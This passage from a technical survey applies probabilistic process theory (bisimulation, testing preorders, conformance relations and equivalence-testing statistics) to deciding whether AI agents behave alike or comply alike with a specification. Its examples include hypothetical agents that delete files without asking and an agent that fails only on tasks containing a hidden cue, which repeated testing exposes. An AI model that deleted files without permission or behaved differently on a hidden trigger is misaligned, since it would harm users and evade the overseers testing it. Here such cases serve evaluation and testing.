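With Q, either bet matches only one of the two possible replies, so the coin that selects the question always makes the chance of success ½. Deng and colleagues give the set of success probabilities as {0, ½, 1} for P and {½} for Q. P's highest probability, 1, is greater than Q's, so P is not below Q in the may preorder. P's lowest probability, 0, is less than Q's, so Q is not below P in the must preorder.

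Exchanging "euro" and "yen" in the test swaps the two results, so Q gives {0, ½, 1} and P gives {½}. Neither process is therefore below the other in either preorder.

### Knowledge of the hidden state

The results of 1 and 0 in the table require a bet that depends on the hidden coin. A tester who sees only the conversation has nothing to base such a bet on, so they must place the same bet in both states or choose at random. Either way, the test succeeds with probability ½ on both processes.

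The preorders are defined over all resolutions, including those that use hidden information. This is a sensible precaution if the context might have that information, for example if another agent can read the assistant's notes or a user can see its reasoning on a second screen. But if nothing outside the assistant can access its hidden state, T wrongly separates two processes that no real context can distinguish.

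The random choice of question in T is not essential. A test can instead leave the question open, succeeding on "French" if it asks about the language and on "yen" if it asks about the currency. Someone who knows P's country can always ask the question that succeeds, or always the one that fails, so the chance of success can be 1 or 0. With Q, both questions succeed or both fail, so the chance is ½ whichever is asked. Bernardo and colleagues use a test without coin flips on a similar pair and obtain the same extreme values, 1 and 0 for one process and ½ for the other.

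Hidden knowledge can also show up in ordinary logs. If P's users know the country and choose their questions accordingly, half of all conversations could contain the reply "French" and the other half "yen". Q cannot produce such a log, whatever its users ask, because both replies require heads. *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Processes* (Cheung, Stoelinga and Vaandrager, 2007) gives this kind of comparison a statistical basis. It defines two processes as equivalent if no finite test, based on hypothesis testing, distinguishes them, and proves that this holds exactly when the two can produce the same distributions of action sequences as the open choices vary.

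### Replay and bisimulation

A tester who can replay P or Q from the point just after the opening request can identify the process with certainty from a single replay, without knowing how the hidden coin landed. The tester asks about the language, returns to the saved point and asks about the currency. P gives "French, euro" or "Japanese, yen", and Q gives "French, yen" or "Japanese, euro".

The tester cannot distinguish P from Q by restarting from the opening request. The assistant flips its coin again, so each of the four possible pairs of replies has probability ¼ under both P and Q.

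| Tester | Can it separate P from Q? |
| --- | --- |
| Asks one question per run | No |
| Asks both questions, in two fresh runs | No |
| Asks both questions from one saved state | Yes, with certainty |
| Applies T without knowing the hidden state | No |
| Applies T and bets with knowledge of the hidden state | Yes |

Bisimulation gives the same verdict as a tester who can replay. It requires P and Q to reach matching states with equal probability after the opening request. P can reach a state in which it would answer "French" to one question and "euro" to the other, but Q cannot. P and Q are therefore not bisimilar, although their transducers are equal. Which verdict matters depends on the class of contexts. Transducer equality is enough for a user who has one conversation and no access to hidden state.

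van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues (2005), in *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, make the link between replay and bisimulation exact. They picture a process as a black box with one button for each action. A button either goes down, and the process moves invisibly to a new state, or it stays up. The tester can save and restore the state at any time, which amounts to making copies of it. Restoring a state keeps the random draws that led to it, but the process makes new draws from then on.

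Van Breugel and colleagues use tests in which the tester can press a button and continue, or copy the state and require both copies to pass. Crubillé and Dal Lago turned tests of this kind into call-by-value contexts. Van Breugel and colleagues prove that two states are bisimilar exactly when they pass every such test with the same probability, even if the process has a continuum of states. To distinguish P from Q, a tester can make the opening request, copy the resulting state, and ask for "French" on one copy and "euro" on the other. P passes with probability ½ and Q with probability 0.

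Deng and Feng (2017), in *Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence*, prove the finite case with elementary algebra, and their argument shows why copies are so powerful. They put two states of a system in the same class if both pass every test with equal probability. Suppose two states from one class both perform the action a, and let x_i be the difference between their probabilities of reaching class i. To prove that this grouping is a bisimulation, one must show that every x_i is zero.

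Suppose first that some test t has a different, positive success probability p_i in each class. A combined test performs a and then runs m copies of t. Since the two original states pass this test equally often,

p_1^m x_1 + p_2^m x_2 + … + p_n^m x_n = 0

for every m from 1 to n. These are n independent equations in n unknowns, because the p_i are distinct and positive, so every x_i is zero. If no test separates all the classes in this way, Deng and Feng construct one that gives distinct positive values to some of them and zero to the rest. They solve for those classes and repeat the argument on the others.

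A single use of t gives only the average of the p_i, but m copies give the average of their m-th powers, and enough of these averages determine the hidden distribution. This is also why two runs per task revealed the variance between tasks.

### Separation with near certainty

Unequal success probabilities may be very close, but copying can make the difference between two processes almost certain to show. Larsen and Skou proved this in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing* (1989), which introduced the approach that later work builds on. As Bernardo and colleagues describe the result, for any two processes that are not bisimilar, some copying test distinguishes them with probability as close to 1 as desired.

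An example from van Breugel and colleagues, built like F and G in the λ-calculus, shows how the probability of telling two processes apart grows with the number of copies tested. After a, process X flips a fair coin at each press of b to decide whether to accept it, while Y decides with a single flip during a. The tester saves the state after a and presses b on n copies. The results always agree for Y, but for X they all agree only with probability 2 × (½)^n, which is 1 in 512 for ten copies. A tester who answers "Y" when all ten results agree, and "X" otherwise, is always right about Y and right about X more than 99.8% of the time.

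Larsen and Skou's theorem assumes that every transition probability is a whole multiple of some fixed ε > 0. This rules out positive probabilities smaller than ε. It also means that any two unequal probabilities differ by at least ε, so a tester with enough copies of the process can tell them apart.

Any finite process with rational probabilities satisfies the assumption, since its probabilities have a common denominator. So does a language model that samples from probabilities stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are all multiples of 2^(−149). An ε this small is useless in practice, because the number of copies needed to detect a difference of ε grows roughly as 1/ε². Van Breugel and colleagues do not make this assumption, but their theorem guarantees only that some test has unequal success probabilities, with no lower limit on the difference.

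### Testing without copies

It is harder to settle whether tests without copies can detect every failure of bisimilarity. Bernardo and colleagues study this for *reactive* processes, in which each action leads from a given state to a single distribution over next states. They order several equivalences by how finely each distinguishes processes. The coarsest compares the probabilities of action sequences, and finer ones also record which actions the process refuses along the way. P and Q are equivalent even when refusals are recorded. Tests with open choices distinguish more than any of these equivalences, and bisimilarity distinguishes at least as much as those tests.

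Some pairs of processes can be told apart only by a test with both open choices and coin flips. Suppose two processes both perform a and then b, after which c may be available. One flips a fair coin during a to decide whether c will be available, and the other flips it during b. Both complete the full sequence half the time.

The test that separates them offers a choice after a. One option performs b and succeeds if c is then available. The other performs b and then succeeds with probability ½, whatever the process does next. If the process flips its coin before this choice, someone who knows the result can take the first option when c will be available and the second when it will not. This succeeds with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, and the opposite choices succeed with probability ¼. If the process flips its coin during b, the result does not exist yet when the choice is made, so each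 option succeeds with probability ½.

Bernardo and colleagues conjectured in 2014 that, for reactive processes, tests with both open choices and coin flips distinguish exactly the same processes as bisimilarity does. If so, choosing with knowledge of the hidden state can fully replace copying. A tester that can do neither still could not tell P from Q.

### Distances between processes

Bisimilarity, like contextual equivalence, either holds or does not. A bisimulation distance measures how far two processes are from being bisimilar, and it is zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

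Van Breugel and colleagues analyse a version that compares states using numerical measurements. The simplest measurement is the constant 1. Others come from taking the larger or smaller of two measurements, subtracting a constant and replacing any negative result with zero, or looking one action ahead. Looking ahead through an action a means taking the expected value of a measurement after a and multiplying it by a discount factor c, which is at most 1. The distance between two states is the supremum, over all these measurements, of the difference between their values at the two states.

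For P and Q, the distance is c³. One suitable measurement checks whether, after the opening request, the replies to *both* questions fit the same country, which is always true for P and never true for Q. The difference appears only after three actions (the request, a question and a reply), and each action contributes a factor of c. With no discount (c = 1), the distance is 1, the largest possible, although the total variation distance between transcripts of a single conversation is 0.

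Van Breugel and colleagues report that, for any discount factor c below 1 and a finite set of actions, a finite number of measurements is enough to approximate the distance to any accuracy. But discounting also shrinks differences that appear late. If two agents behave identically for the first 100 actions and differ completely afterwards, their distance with c = 0.9 is less than 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. A discounted distance is therefore a poor way to compare agents on long tasks, where the damaging action may come at the end.

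Bisimulation distance also differs from the context distance between programs, in which unlimited copying can amplify a tiny difference towards 1. If two processes differ only in that one accepts b with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.501, their bisimulation distance is at most 0.001, because it compares expected values and does not depend on how often a tester could repeat the experiment.

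### Processes that might never finish

Must-testing treats every endless run as a failure, which is too strict for software that retries. *A model-independent theory of probabilistic testing* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with four processes that differ in how they reach an action a. The columns give the result of a test that succeeds when the process performs a.

| Process | May pass | Must pass | Passes the fair test |
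| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes straight to a | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goes to a or enters an endless loop | Yes | No | No |
| Goes to a or tries again, without limit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loops for ever | No | No | No |

A process passes a *fair* test if success remains possible from every state that the run can reach. Fair testing distinguishes the process that retries from the one that loops forever, which must-testing cannot do, and also from the one that can get trapped.

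Chen and colleagues extend may-testing and fair testing to processes with both nondeterministic and random choices, including processes with loops. They also define two equivalences without an external tester and prove that these coincide with may and fair equivalence. Because these definitions use only the internal steps that all models of computation share, they can be applied to different models of interaction. All these equivalences are preserved when processes are composed.

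In this account, bisimilarity (in a form that ignores internal steps) implies fair equivalence, which implies may equivalence, and neither implication is reversible. A proof of bisimilarity therefore also establishes the other two equivalences, either of which can still hold when bisimilarity fails. Chen and colleagues also prove that tests with coin flips distinguish strictly more than tests without them, so a tester of stochastic policies has a reason to randomise.

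### When a user of an AI system can replay

Whether a user can replay an AI system depends on where the system stores its state. In the simplest case, a language model's next reply depends only on its fixed weights and the visible conversation, so the transcript is the whole state. A user who saves the transcript can resend it to sample as many replies as needed from the same point, or to try different follow-up questions. For example, a tester can draw 1,000 samples of the twentieth reply without regenerating the first nineteen.

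For two models of this kind, replay saves work but reveals only differences already present in their transducers. If their reply probabilities agree after every transcript, pairing states with the same transcript gives a bisimulation. A model of this kind cannot behave like P or Q, because it has nowhere to store its choice of country. If it answers each question by a fair coin flip, replay from the saved request produces all four pairs of replies.

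An assistant may keep hidden memory, such as reasoning that the user never sees, notes from earlier conversations, or files on a server. Resending the visible transcript does not restore this memory, so a tester who mistakes resending for a replay may wrongly conclude that P and Q are equivalent. The company that runs the assistant may be able to save the hidden memory along with the transcript. A button that lets users edit an earlier message provides a true replay only if the service also restores that memory.

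Testing an agent may also require restoring the outside world. A test harness can run the agent in a virtual machine and restore a saved snapshot, which brings back deleted files, but it cannot unsend an email to a real person or return a live website to its earlier state. If the recipient has already answered the email, an agent restored to the moment before sending it faces a different context on the second attempt. A difference between the two continuations might then come from the world rather than the agent's policy.

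## Theory: agreement relative to a specification

Contextual equivalence, testing equivalence and bisimilarity all distinguish two agents if any permitted context can expose a difference between them. But someone replacing an agent often needs to know only how well the old and new agents meet a specification.

### Behaving alike and complying alike

Let P and Q be two policies, C a class of contexts and φ a property that every complete run either satisfies or violates. Write P_K for the distribution of transcripts when P runs in context K, and P_K(φ) for the probability that such a run satisfies φ. Three different claims about P and Q are easy to confuse:

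| Claim | What must hold in every context K in C |
| --- | --- |
| Behavioural agreement within ε | The total variation distance d(P_K, Q_K) is at most ε |
| Joint compliance at level 1 − η | P_K(φ) ≥ 1 − η and Q_K(φ) ≥ 1 − η |
| Equal compliance within ε | P_K(φ) and Q_K(φ) differ by at most ε |

Behavioural agreement implies equal compliance. The runs that satisfy φ form an event, and the total variation distance bounds the difference in probability for every event. Therefore

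|P_K(φ) − Q_K(φ)| ≤ d(P_K, Q_K) ≤ ε.

The same bound holds if a grader gives each run a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. The expected score is the average, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds t. Each of these probabilities differs by at most ε between P and Q, so the expected scores also differ by at most ε.

Joint compliance at level 1 − η implies equal compliance within η, because both probabilities lie between 1 − η and 1. The converse is false, since two agents that always delete files without asking have equal compliance, but both comply with probability 0. If P complies at level 1 − η, and P and Q comply equally within ε, then Q complies at level 1 − η − ε. An engineer can therefore use equal compliance to carry a safety result over from an old model to its replacement.

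Equal compliance does not imply behavioural agreement. Suppose a user asks for an old file to be deleted and says yes whenever the agent asks for permission:

| Run | Probability under P | Probability under Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks, then deletes the file | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Leaves the file alone | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Deletes the file without asking | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Both policies satisfy "never delete a file without asking" with probability 0.98, yet the distance between them is 0.82. The user would notice the difference, because Q hardly ever completes the task. Adding the property "delete the file if the user agrees" to the specification would expose it. If P and Q complied equally within ε with *every* property of runs, they would also agree within ε, since every event is a property. But a real specification lists only a few properties.

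When a specification has several rules, policies need to be compared on how often they satisfy all the rules at once. Suppose a specification has two rules. Policy P breaks both in the same 1% of runs, while policy Q breaks one in 1% of runs and the other in a different 1%. Each rule holds in 99% of runs under both policies, but P satisfies the whole specification in 99% of runs and Q in only 98%.

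Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a 2021 definition by Wang and colleagues that amounts to equal compliance. They object that two systems can meet it while behaving completely differently. This doesn't matter to someone who cares only about φ, but it limits what can be concluded from the definition. Suppose a script approves requests that contain the word "delete" and ignores all others. If P asks whether it may "delete" a file and Q asks whether it may "remove" it, both always ask first, but P's clean-up finishes and Q's stalls. Contextual equivalence would rule out this difference, whereas equal compliance guarantees agreement only on the properties that someone has compared.

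### Refinement and input-output conformance

A one-sided guarantee is often enough. An implementation *refines* a specification if the specification allows every run the implementation can produce. Any property that holds for all runs the specification allows then holds for all runs of the implementation. An agent that always greets users in English refines a specification that allows English or French.

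Refinement in this simple form has two drawbacks for interactive systems. An agent that never responds refines almost any specification, because it produces no forbidden output. And few specifications cover every input a user might send, so an agent that accepts an unforeseen input has a run that the specification does not contain.

Jan Tretmans's input-output conformance relation, ioco, deals with both. Gerhold and Stoelinga (2015), in *ioco theory for probabilistic automata*, give its definition. A trace is a finite sequence of inputs and outputs, and out_I(σ) is the set of outputs that a system I can produce next after the trace σ. An implementation I conforms to a specification S if

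out_I(σ) ⊆ out_S(σ) for every trace σ of S.

Silence counts as an output, so an implementation that stays silent where the specification S requires a response does not conform. The implementation must accept every input at any time, but S need not. After an input that S does not cover, the implementation may do anything.

Suppose a specification requires an agent to respond to the command "clean up" by either asking which files to delete or reporting that there is nothing to clean. If the user then names a file, the agent must delete it. The specification covers no other replies.

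| Agent | Conforms? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always asks after "clean up" | Yes | Asking is one of the two permitted outputs |
| Deletes files immediately after "clean up" | No | Deletion is not a permitted output there |
| Does nothing after "clean up" | No | Silence is not a permitted output there |
| Asks, receives the reply "no" and deletes everything | Yes | The specification contains no trace with "no" |

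The last row shows a fault in the specification that a test based on ioco cannot find. To fix it, the specification's author has to add the reply "no" and list the outputs that may follow. If a specification accepts every input in every state, it has no such gap, and ioco requires exactly that every trace of the implementation is also a trace of the specification.

### Conformance with probabilities

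Since ioco compares sets of possible outputs, it ignores how often each one occurs. Gerhold and Stoelinga illustrate this with a music player whose specification requires "shuffle" to play each song with equal probability. With ten songs, a player that plays one song 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time still conforms under ioco, because it plays only those ten songs.

Their probabilistic version, pioco, also compares probabilities. It uses a hypothetical scheduler to settle choices that the specification leaves open. The scheduler can use the history so far, make random choices and stop the run at any point. Each scheduler turns a system into a probability distribution over traces, called a trace distribution. An implementation I conforms to a specification S under pioco if, for every length k and every trace distribution H that S can produce in k steps, every extension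 of H by one more output that is possible in I is also possible in S.

Under pioco, as under the testing preorders, an agent that flips a fair coin to decide whether to greet users in English or French conforms to a specification that leaves the choice open, because some scheduler for the specification picks each language with probability 1/2. If the specification requires the coin flip, an agent that is free to choose does not conform, since it might always pick English. Gerhold and Stoelinga prove that pioco and ioco agree for systems without random choices.

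Open choices do not make frequencies meaningless. Stoelinga and Vaandrager, in *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Automata*, give an example that also works for a music player. Suppose the player may use either of two playlists each time:

- The first gives song b with probability ⅓ and song c with probability ⅔.
- The second gives song b with probability ¼ and song d with probability ¾.

The specification does not say how often to use each playlist, so the share of each song need not settle down. But every playlist produces b in a fixed proportion to its other song, so over many plays

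number of b ≈ ½ × number of c + ⅓ × number of d.

A player that has played c 200 times and d 300 times should have played b about 200 times. If it has played b 400 times, no sequence of choices between the playlists plausibly explains the counts.

To test a real system, Gerhold and Stoelinga add a statistical verdict to the usual check for forbidden outputs. The tester runs the system many times and checks whether the observed frequencies are plausible under some way of settling the open choices. For a system that should choose between two outputs with equal probability, they use 100 runs and allow a 5% risk of failing a correct system. The system passes if each output occurs between 40 and 60 times. A system that chose one output with probability 0.55 would still pass more than 80% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence against small deviations.

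### Agreement only in environments that can occur

A specification can also restrict the contexts by stating what the environment will and will not do. In *A context dependent equivalence between processes* (1987), Kim Larsen built such information into bisimulation. In *Context-Dependent Bisimulation between Processes*, Larsen wanted a more flexible way to develop and verify a large system piece by piece, where each component only has to work in its intended context.

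The environment is also described as a process. Processes P and Q are equivalent in environment E if, for every action a that E allows and P can perform, Q can also perform a, and the resulting processes are equivalent in the environment that E becomes after a. The same must hold with P and Q exchanged. Actions that E does not allow at that point are ignored.

For example, suppose two email assistants differ only when a user gives the command "send" before running a spelling check. One sends the draft and the other refuses. The assistants are equivalent in an app whose "send" button appears only after the check. If the developer later makes the button available from the start, the new environment is more permissive, since it allows everything the old one did and more, and the assistants are no longer equivalent. However, equivalence in a more permissive environment carries over to a more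 restrictive one.

Software around a model can sometimes enforce a restriction on the environment, but many restrictions hold only most of the time. Suppose a deployment behaves like a context in the class C with probability 1 − η and like some other context with probability η. If two policies agree within ε in every context in C, the distance between them in this deployment is at most

(1 − η)ε + η,

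because the distance outside C can be no greater than 1. Agent B and its ideal counterpart, for example, differ only on the 1 task in 1,000 that contains the cue, so they are at most 0.001 apart on a random task. Over 1,000 tasks, however, the cue turns up at least once with probability 0.63.

### Conformance within a tolerance

Physical systems rarely match a specification exactly, so engineers allow small errors in measured quantities. A tolerance can allow errors in one kind of output and none in another. Hierons and Mousavi (2025), in *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability*, discuss a thermostat that should switch its heater on when the room cools to 19 degrees. Under a tolerance of half a degree, an implementation whose temperatures are off by 0.5 degrees conforms. An implementation that outputs "off" where the specification has "on" does not conform under any tolerance, because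 the definition puts these two outputs infinitely far apart.

Hierons and Mousavi also construct finite test suites that detect every non-conforming implementation, provided that the implementation is deterministic and has no more than a stated number of states. Standard methods for building such suites use input sequences that make different states produce different outputs. These methods can miss faults when conformance allows a tolerance, so Hierons and Mousavi require sequences that separate the states more strongly. Passing such a suite proves conformance under these conditions, but a stochastic language model is not deterministic and has far too many states for a bound on their number to help.

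For stochastic systems, Qin and colleagues compare individual runs. They feed the same input to two systems, record the runs X and Y, and measure how far apart these are by some distance D, such as the largest gap between two vehicles' positions at any moment. The systems are conformant with radius r and failure probability δ if

Pr(D(X, Y) ≤ r) ≥ 1 − δ.

The definition leads to a transference result, which carries a guarantee from one system to the other. Let S(X) be a score for how well a run X meets a specification, and suppose that the scores of two runs at distance D differ by at most H × D, for some constant H. If the first system scores at least c with probability at least 1 − α, the second scores at least c − Hr with probability at least 1 − α − δ. The second system can score below c − Hr only if the first system's run scores below c or the two runs are more than r apart, and the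 probabilities of these events add up to at most α + δ.

#### Estimating the radius

Qin and colleagues estimate r by conformal prediction, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions. The tester collects k pairs of runs, sorts their distances from smallest to largest, and uses as r the distance in position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 pairs and δ = 0.05, this is the 95th. A new pair is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its distance is no larger than the 95th with probability at least 95%. With fewer than 19 pairs at the same δ, the required position is past the end of the list, so the method gives no finite radius.

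The 95% is an average over all the sets of pairs the tester might have collected, so the radius from a particular set can cover less than 95% of new pairs. In an experiment with two controllers for a simulated car, Qin and colleagues used 50 pairs to set the radius and 1,000 new pairs to check it. Depending on the choice of distance, between 93.7% and 98.7% of the new pairs fell within the radius.

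The same experiment shows that the transference guarantee can be loose. The score was positive when the car followed its prescribed path, and larger when it did so with more margin. The first controller scored at least 0.31 in 95% of runs, and the radius was 0.71, also at the 95% level. Transference therefore guaranteed only that the second controller would score at least −0.40 in 90% of runs, which does not establish that it stays on the path. Measured directly, the second controller had a positive score of 0.11. In another case, two lane-keeping controllers had to stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre, and the radius was 1.88. The guarantee would carry over to the second controller only if the first stayed within 0.37.

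If an attacker may choose the input, Qin and colleagues require the runs to be close for all inputs at once. They divide the input space into cells, estimate a radius for each and add an allowance for variation within a cell. For the car, 25 cells were enough to cover the starting positions. But their proof uses the same failure probability δ for the guarantee over all cells as for the guarantee on each cell. In general, if each of 25 guarantees fails with probability δ, the probability that at least one fails can be up to 25δ. The space of possible prompts to a language model is also far too large to divide this way.

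#### How to pair the runs

Under this definition, a stochastic system may not even conform to itself. Qin and colleagues consider two systems that each output a random number, uniform between 0 and a. With a = 1, two independent outputs lie within 0.1 of each other only 19% of the time, although the systems are identical. A chatbot would also fail to conform to itself, because two independent replies rarely have the same wording. Conversely, a system that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 0.1 conform perfectly with radius 0.1, although their total variation distance is 1.

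The problem comes from pairing runs independently, which transference does not require. Its conclusion concerns only the second system, so the argument works for any way of pairing the first system's runs with the second's. If the two distributions are identical, each run can be paired with a copy of itself, and r and δ are both 0. By the coupling lemma, the best pairing makes the two runs differ with probability equal to the total variation distance. With r = 0 and δ = ε, transference then gives the same bound as behavioural agreement, which is that compliance falls by at most ε. A tester with black-box access usually can't arrange the best pairing, and independent pairs give a valid but often much weaker guarantee.

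### Why a goal cannot single out a stochastic policy

A specification can set a goal instead of listing permitted behaviour. A policy is then correct if it achieves the goal as reliably as possible. McGregor and colleagues study environments that can produce a success signal at each step, with a probability that depends on the history. The policy never sees the signal, and the goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. A policy is uniquely optimal if every other policy has a lower probability of success. They prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some environment of this kind exactly when it is deterministic.

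To see why a stochastic policy can't be uniquely optimal, suppose that after some history it chooses action a with probability 0.7 and action b with probability 0.3. One could produce the same behaviour by flipping a biased coin before the run starts and then following one of two other policies, which differ from the original only in always choosing a, or always choosing b, after that history. The original's probability of success is therefore

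0.7 × (success with a) + 0.3 × (success with b).

An average cannot exceed both of its parts, so at least one of the other two policies does as well as the original.

For the other direction, McGregor and colleagues construct an environment for any given deterministic policy. The environment sends random inputs and signals success with probability ¾ at each step for as long as the policy being tested acts as the given policy prescribes. After the first departure, it never signals success again. The prescribed policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy has some chance of departing before the first success, and therefore of failing. For example, a policy that departs at its first action with probability 0.1 fails with probability at least ¼ × 0.1 = 0.025.

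A goal of this kind can therefore allow randomness but never require it. For any success condition on the music player, some deterministic player meets it at least as often as a fair shuffle does. If two actions are both optimal, so is every mixture of them, which means two optimal policies can behave very differently. A specification that requires randomness, such as one for a system that selects tax returns for random audits, has to state the probabilities, as pioco allows. A training objective can also favour a particular stochastic policy if it adds a term to the success condition, such as a penalty for deviating from a reference policy's probabilities.

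The theorem covers any class of policies that includes all the deterministic ones, but it can fail for more restricted classes. McGregor and colleagues give the example of an absent-minded driver on a motorway with identical exits, who must turn off at the second exit but can't remember passing the first. Both deterministic policies available to this driver fail, because always continuing means never turning off and always turning off means leaving at the first exit. A driver who continues with probability p at every exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which has its unique maximum of ¼ at p = ½, so the best memoryless policy is to flip a fair coin at each exit.

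The earlier argument fails because it needs a coin flip before the run starts, and a driver without memory would forget the result. A language model can be in the same position if a program calls it repeatedly with an identical prompt and keeps no record of earlier calls. Giving the model a record would remove the reason to randomise, since a driver who remembers passing the first exit can succeed every time.

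### Specifications written in prose

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should act and why, must be interpreted. The property φ is therefore not fixed until a judge, either a person or a model, decides which transcripts comply. The judge becomes part of the observation, because the tester records the judge's verdict instead of φ itself.

Suppose the specification says "ask a clarifying question before deleting files". Policy P always lists the files it wants to delete and asks for approval. Policy Q does the same in 70% of runs but asks only "Shall I tidy up?" in the other 30%. A lenient judge passes every run of both policies and finds equal compliance, while a strict judge passes every run of P but only 70% of Q's. The result depends on how the judge reads the specification, which a reader cannot tell from the statement "the models comply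 equally" alone.

A judge's errors limit what its verdicts can establish. If the judge misclassifies at most a fraction ρ of each policy's runs, each measured pass rate is off by at most ρ, and the gap between the two rates by at most 2ρ. With ρ = 0.05, a measured tie is compatible with a true gap of up to 10 percentage points. But a judge who sees only transcripts cannot create a difference between policies that behave identically, because the gap between their true pass rates is at most the distance between their transcripts. This no longer holds if the judge knows which model produced each transcript, or if a different judge assesses each model.

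*SpecEval* (2025) automatically audits models against their developers' specifications. It extracts statements about behaviour from a specification, generates prompts that target each one, and uses language models to judge the responses. It checks whether a developer's specification, its model's behaviour and its model's verdicts as a judge are consistent with one another. The audit covered 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20% between developers. A developer cannot easily dismiss a failure identified by its own model. A pass is less informative because the model may misread a statement in the same way when it responds and when it judges.

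*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for weaknesses in model specifications. Its scenarios force a model to choose between two legitimate principles that it cannot satisfy together. The study compared twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found more than 70,000 scenarios in which their responses diverged significantly. Strong divergence was a good predictor of problems in the specifications, including contradictory principles and ambiguous passages.

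Divergence alone does not show that any of these models broke a rule. If a passage allows two responses, two models can respond differently and both comply. If two principles contradict each other, no response satisfies both, and the verdict depends on which principle the judge prioritizes.

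## Statistics: what a finite number of random tests can show

Joint compliance and equal compliance are claims about probabilities, but a tester sees only counts of passes and failures. In the simplest useful case, a tester runs one policy on n tasks drawn independently from a fixed source, and no run fails.

### A bound from clean runs

If the policy fails each run with probability p, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every p for which this probability is below 5%. The boundary lies where

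(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the rule of three is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. At 95% confidence, 300 runs without a failure therefore bound the failure rate at about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 such runs.

The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure rather than any particular policy. A policy with a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000 has at most a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure, so a company that tests 100 such policies can expect up to five of them to show no failures. One failure in the 2,995 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.001 to about 0.0016.

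### Showing that two failure rates are equal

To decide whether one model can replace another, a tester has to compare their rates. A common mistake is to run an ordinary significance test, find no significant difference and conclude that the models are equivalent. The null hypothesis is that the rates are equal, and the tester rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. With few runs, almost any data are compatible with equal rates.

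For example, suppose P fails 0.1% of runs and Q fails 1%, and we run each 100 times. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts, finds Q significantly worse at the 5% level only if Q fails at least five times, even when P never fails. Q fails that often in fewer than 1% of such experiments, so the test will almost always miss this tenfold difference. Using fewer tasks makes a miss even more likely.

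An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the two rates differ by at least a tolerance Δ. The tester declares equivalence only if the test rejects this assumption. In the usual version, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −Δ and Δ, which limits the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. A tester who runs too few tasks therefore cannot declare equivalence.

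If both policies have the same true rate p, the number of runs needed for each is approximately

n = (z_(1−α) + z_(1−β/2))² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ².

Here α is the risk of declaring equivalence when the rates differ by Δ, and 1 − β is the power, the chance of declaring equivalence when the rates are equal. The number z_q is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. The formula halves β because the estimated difference can, by chance, be too far from zero in either direction.

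With p = 0.001, Δ = 0.0005, α = 0.05 and 80% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 1.282, so

n = 2.927² × 0.001998 / 0.0005² ≈ 68,000.

Each policy then fails about 68 times, and the tester declares equivalence if the two counts differ by less than about 15. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of runs. The formula assumes that the two policies' true failure rates are equal. If Q's true rate is 0.00125, which is well within the tolerance, 80% power requires about 222,000 runs per policy. An engineer who only needs to know that the new policy is not worse by more than Δ can replace z_(1−β/2) with z_(1−β), which reduces the original 68,000 runs per policy to about 49,000.

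### Repeating the tasks that failed

Agents A and B fail equally often on random tasks, so they would usually pass this equivalence test. Exposing agent B takes repeats.

Running every task twice can distinguish the agents only if at least one task contains agent B's cue. A 95% chance of including such a task again requires 2,995 tasks, or 5,990 runs. Agent A has only a 0.3% chance of failing even one of those tasks twice.

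Nearly all the second runs repeat tasks that the agent has already passed. A tester who repeats only failed tasks still needs about 2,995 first runs to be 95% sure of finding at least one failure. Repeating that failed task once is then nearly decisive, because agent A would fail it again with a probability of only 0.001.

Testing less extreme agents takes a few more repeats. If an agent's cue appears in 2 out of 1,000 tasks and makes it fail half the time, its overall failure rate is also 0.001. After a first failure, five repeats of the task would all pass with probability 1/32, so five are usually enough to show that the failure depends on the task, but not which feature of the task causes it.

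### From one rate to a whole distribution

Behavioural agreement requires two policies to match on every possible transcript, not just in how often they pass. The rule that accepts 40 to 60 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin comes from Stoelinga and Vaandrager's account of how a tester can observe a distribution. They imagine a black box with a reset button and a display that shows the current action. The tester runs the box many times and records how often each sequence of actions occurs.

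Such a record counts as an observation of a system if its frequencies are within a permitted distance of the ones expected from that system. The permitted distance is the smallest one that covers more than 95% of the records the system would produce. For 100 tosses of a fair coin it is 10 heads, because 96.5% of records have 40 to 60 heads and only 94.3% have 41 to 59. A record with 42 heads is therefore an observation of the fair coin, but one with 38 is not. If systems have finitely many options at every step, enough restarts will reveal any difference in the distributions of action sequences they can produce, but the theory gives no practical limit on how many restarts are enough.

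Frequencies also leave out the order of the results. A record of 1,000 heads followed by 1,000 tails has the frequencies expected of a fair coin, although a fair coin would hardly ever produce it. A company could cause the same pattern by switching to a different model halfway through a test.

#### How many samples a distribution needs

*Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) gives the general form of the problem. A tester knows a distribution q over N outcomes and can draw samples from an unknown distribution p. With probability at least 1 − δ, the tester must accept if p = q and reject if the total variation distance between them is at least ε. If the distance is positive but below ε, the tester may give either answer.

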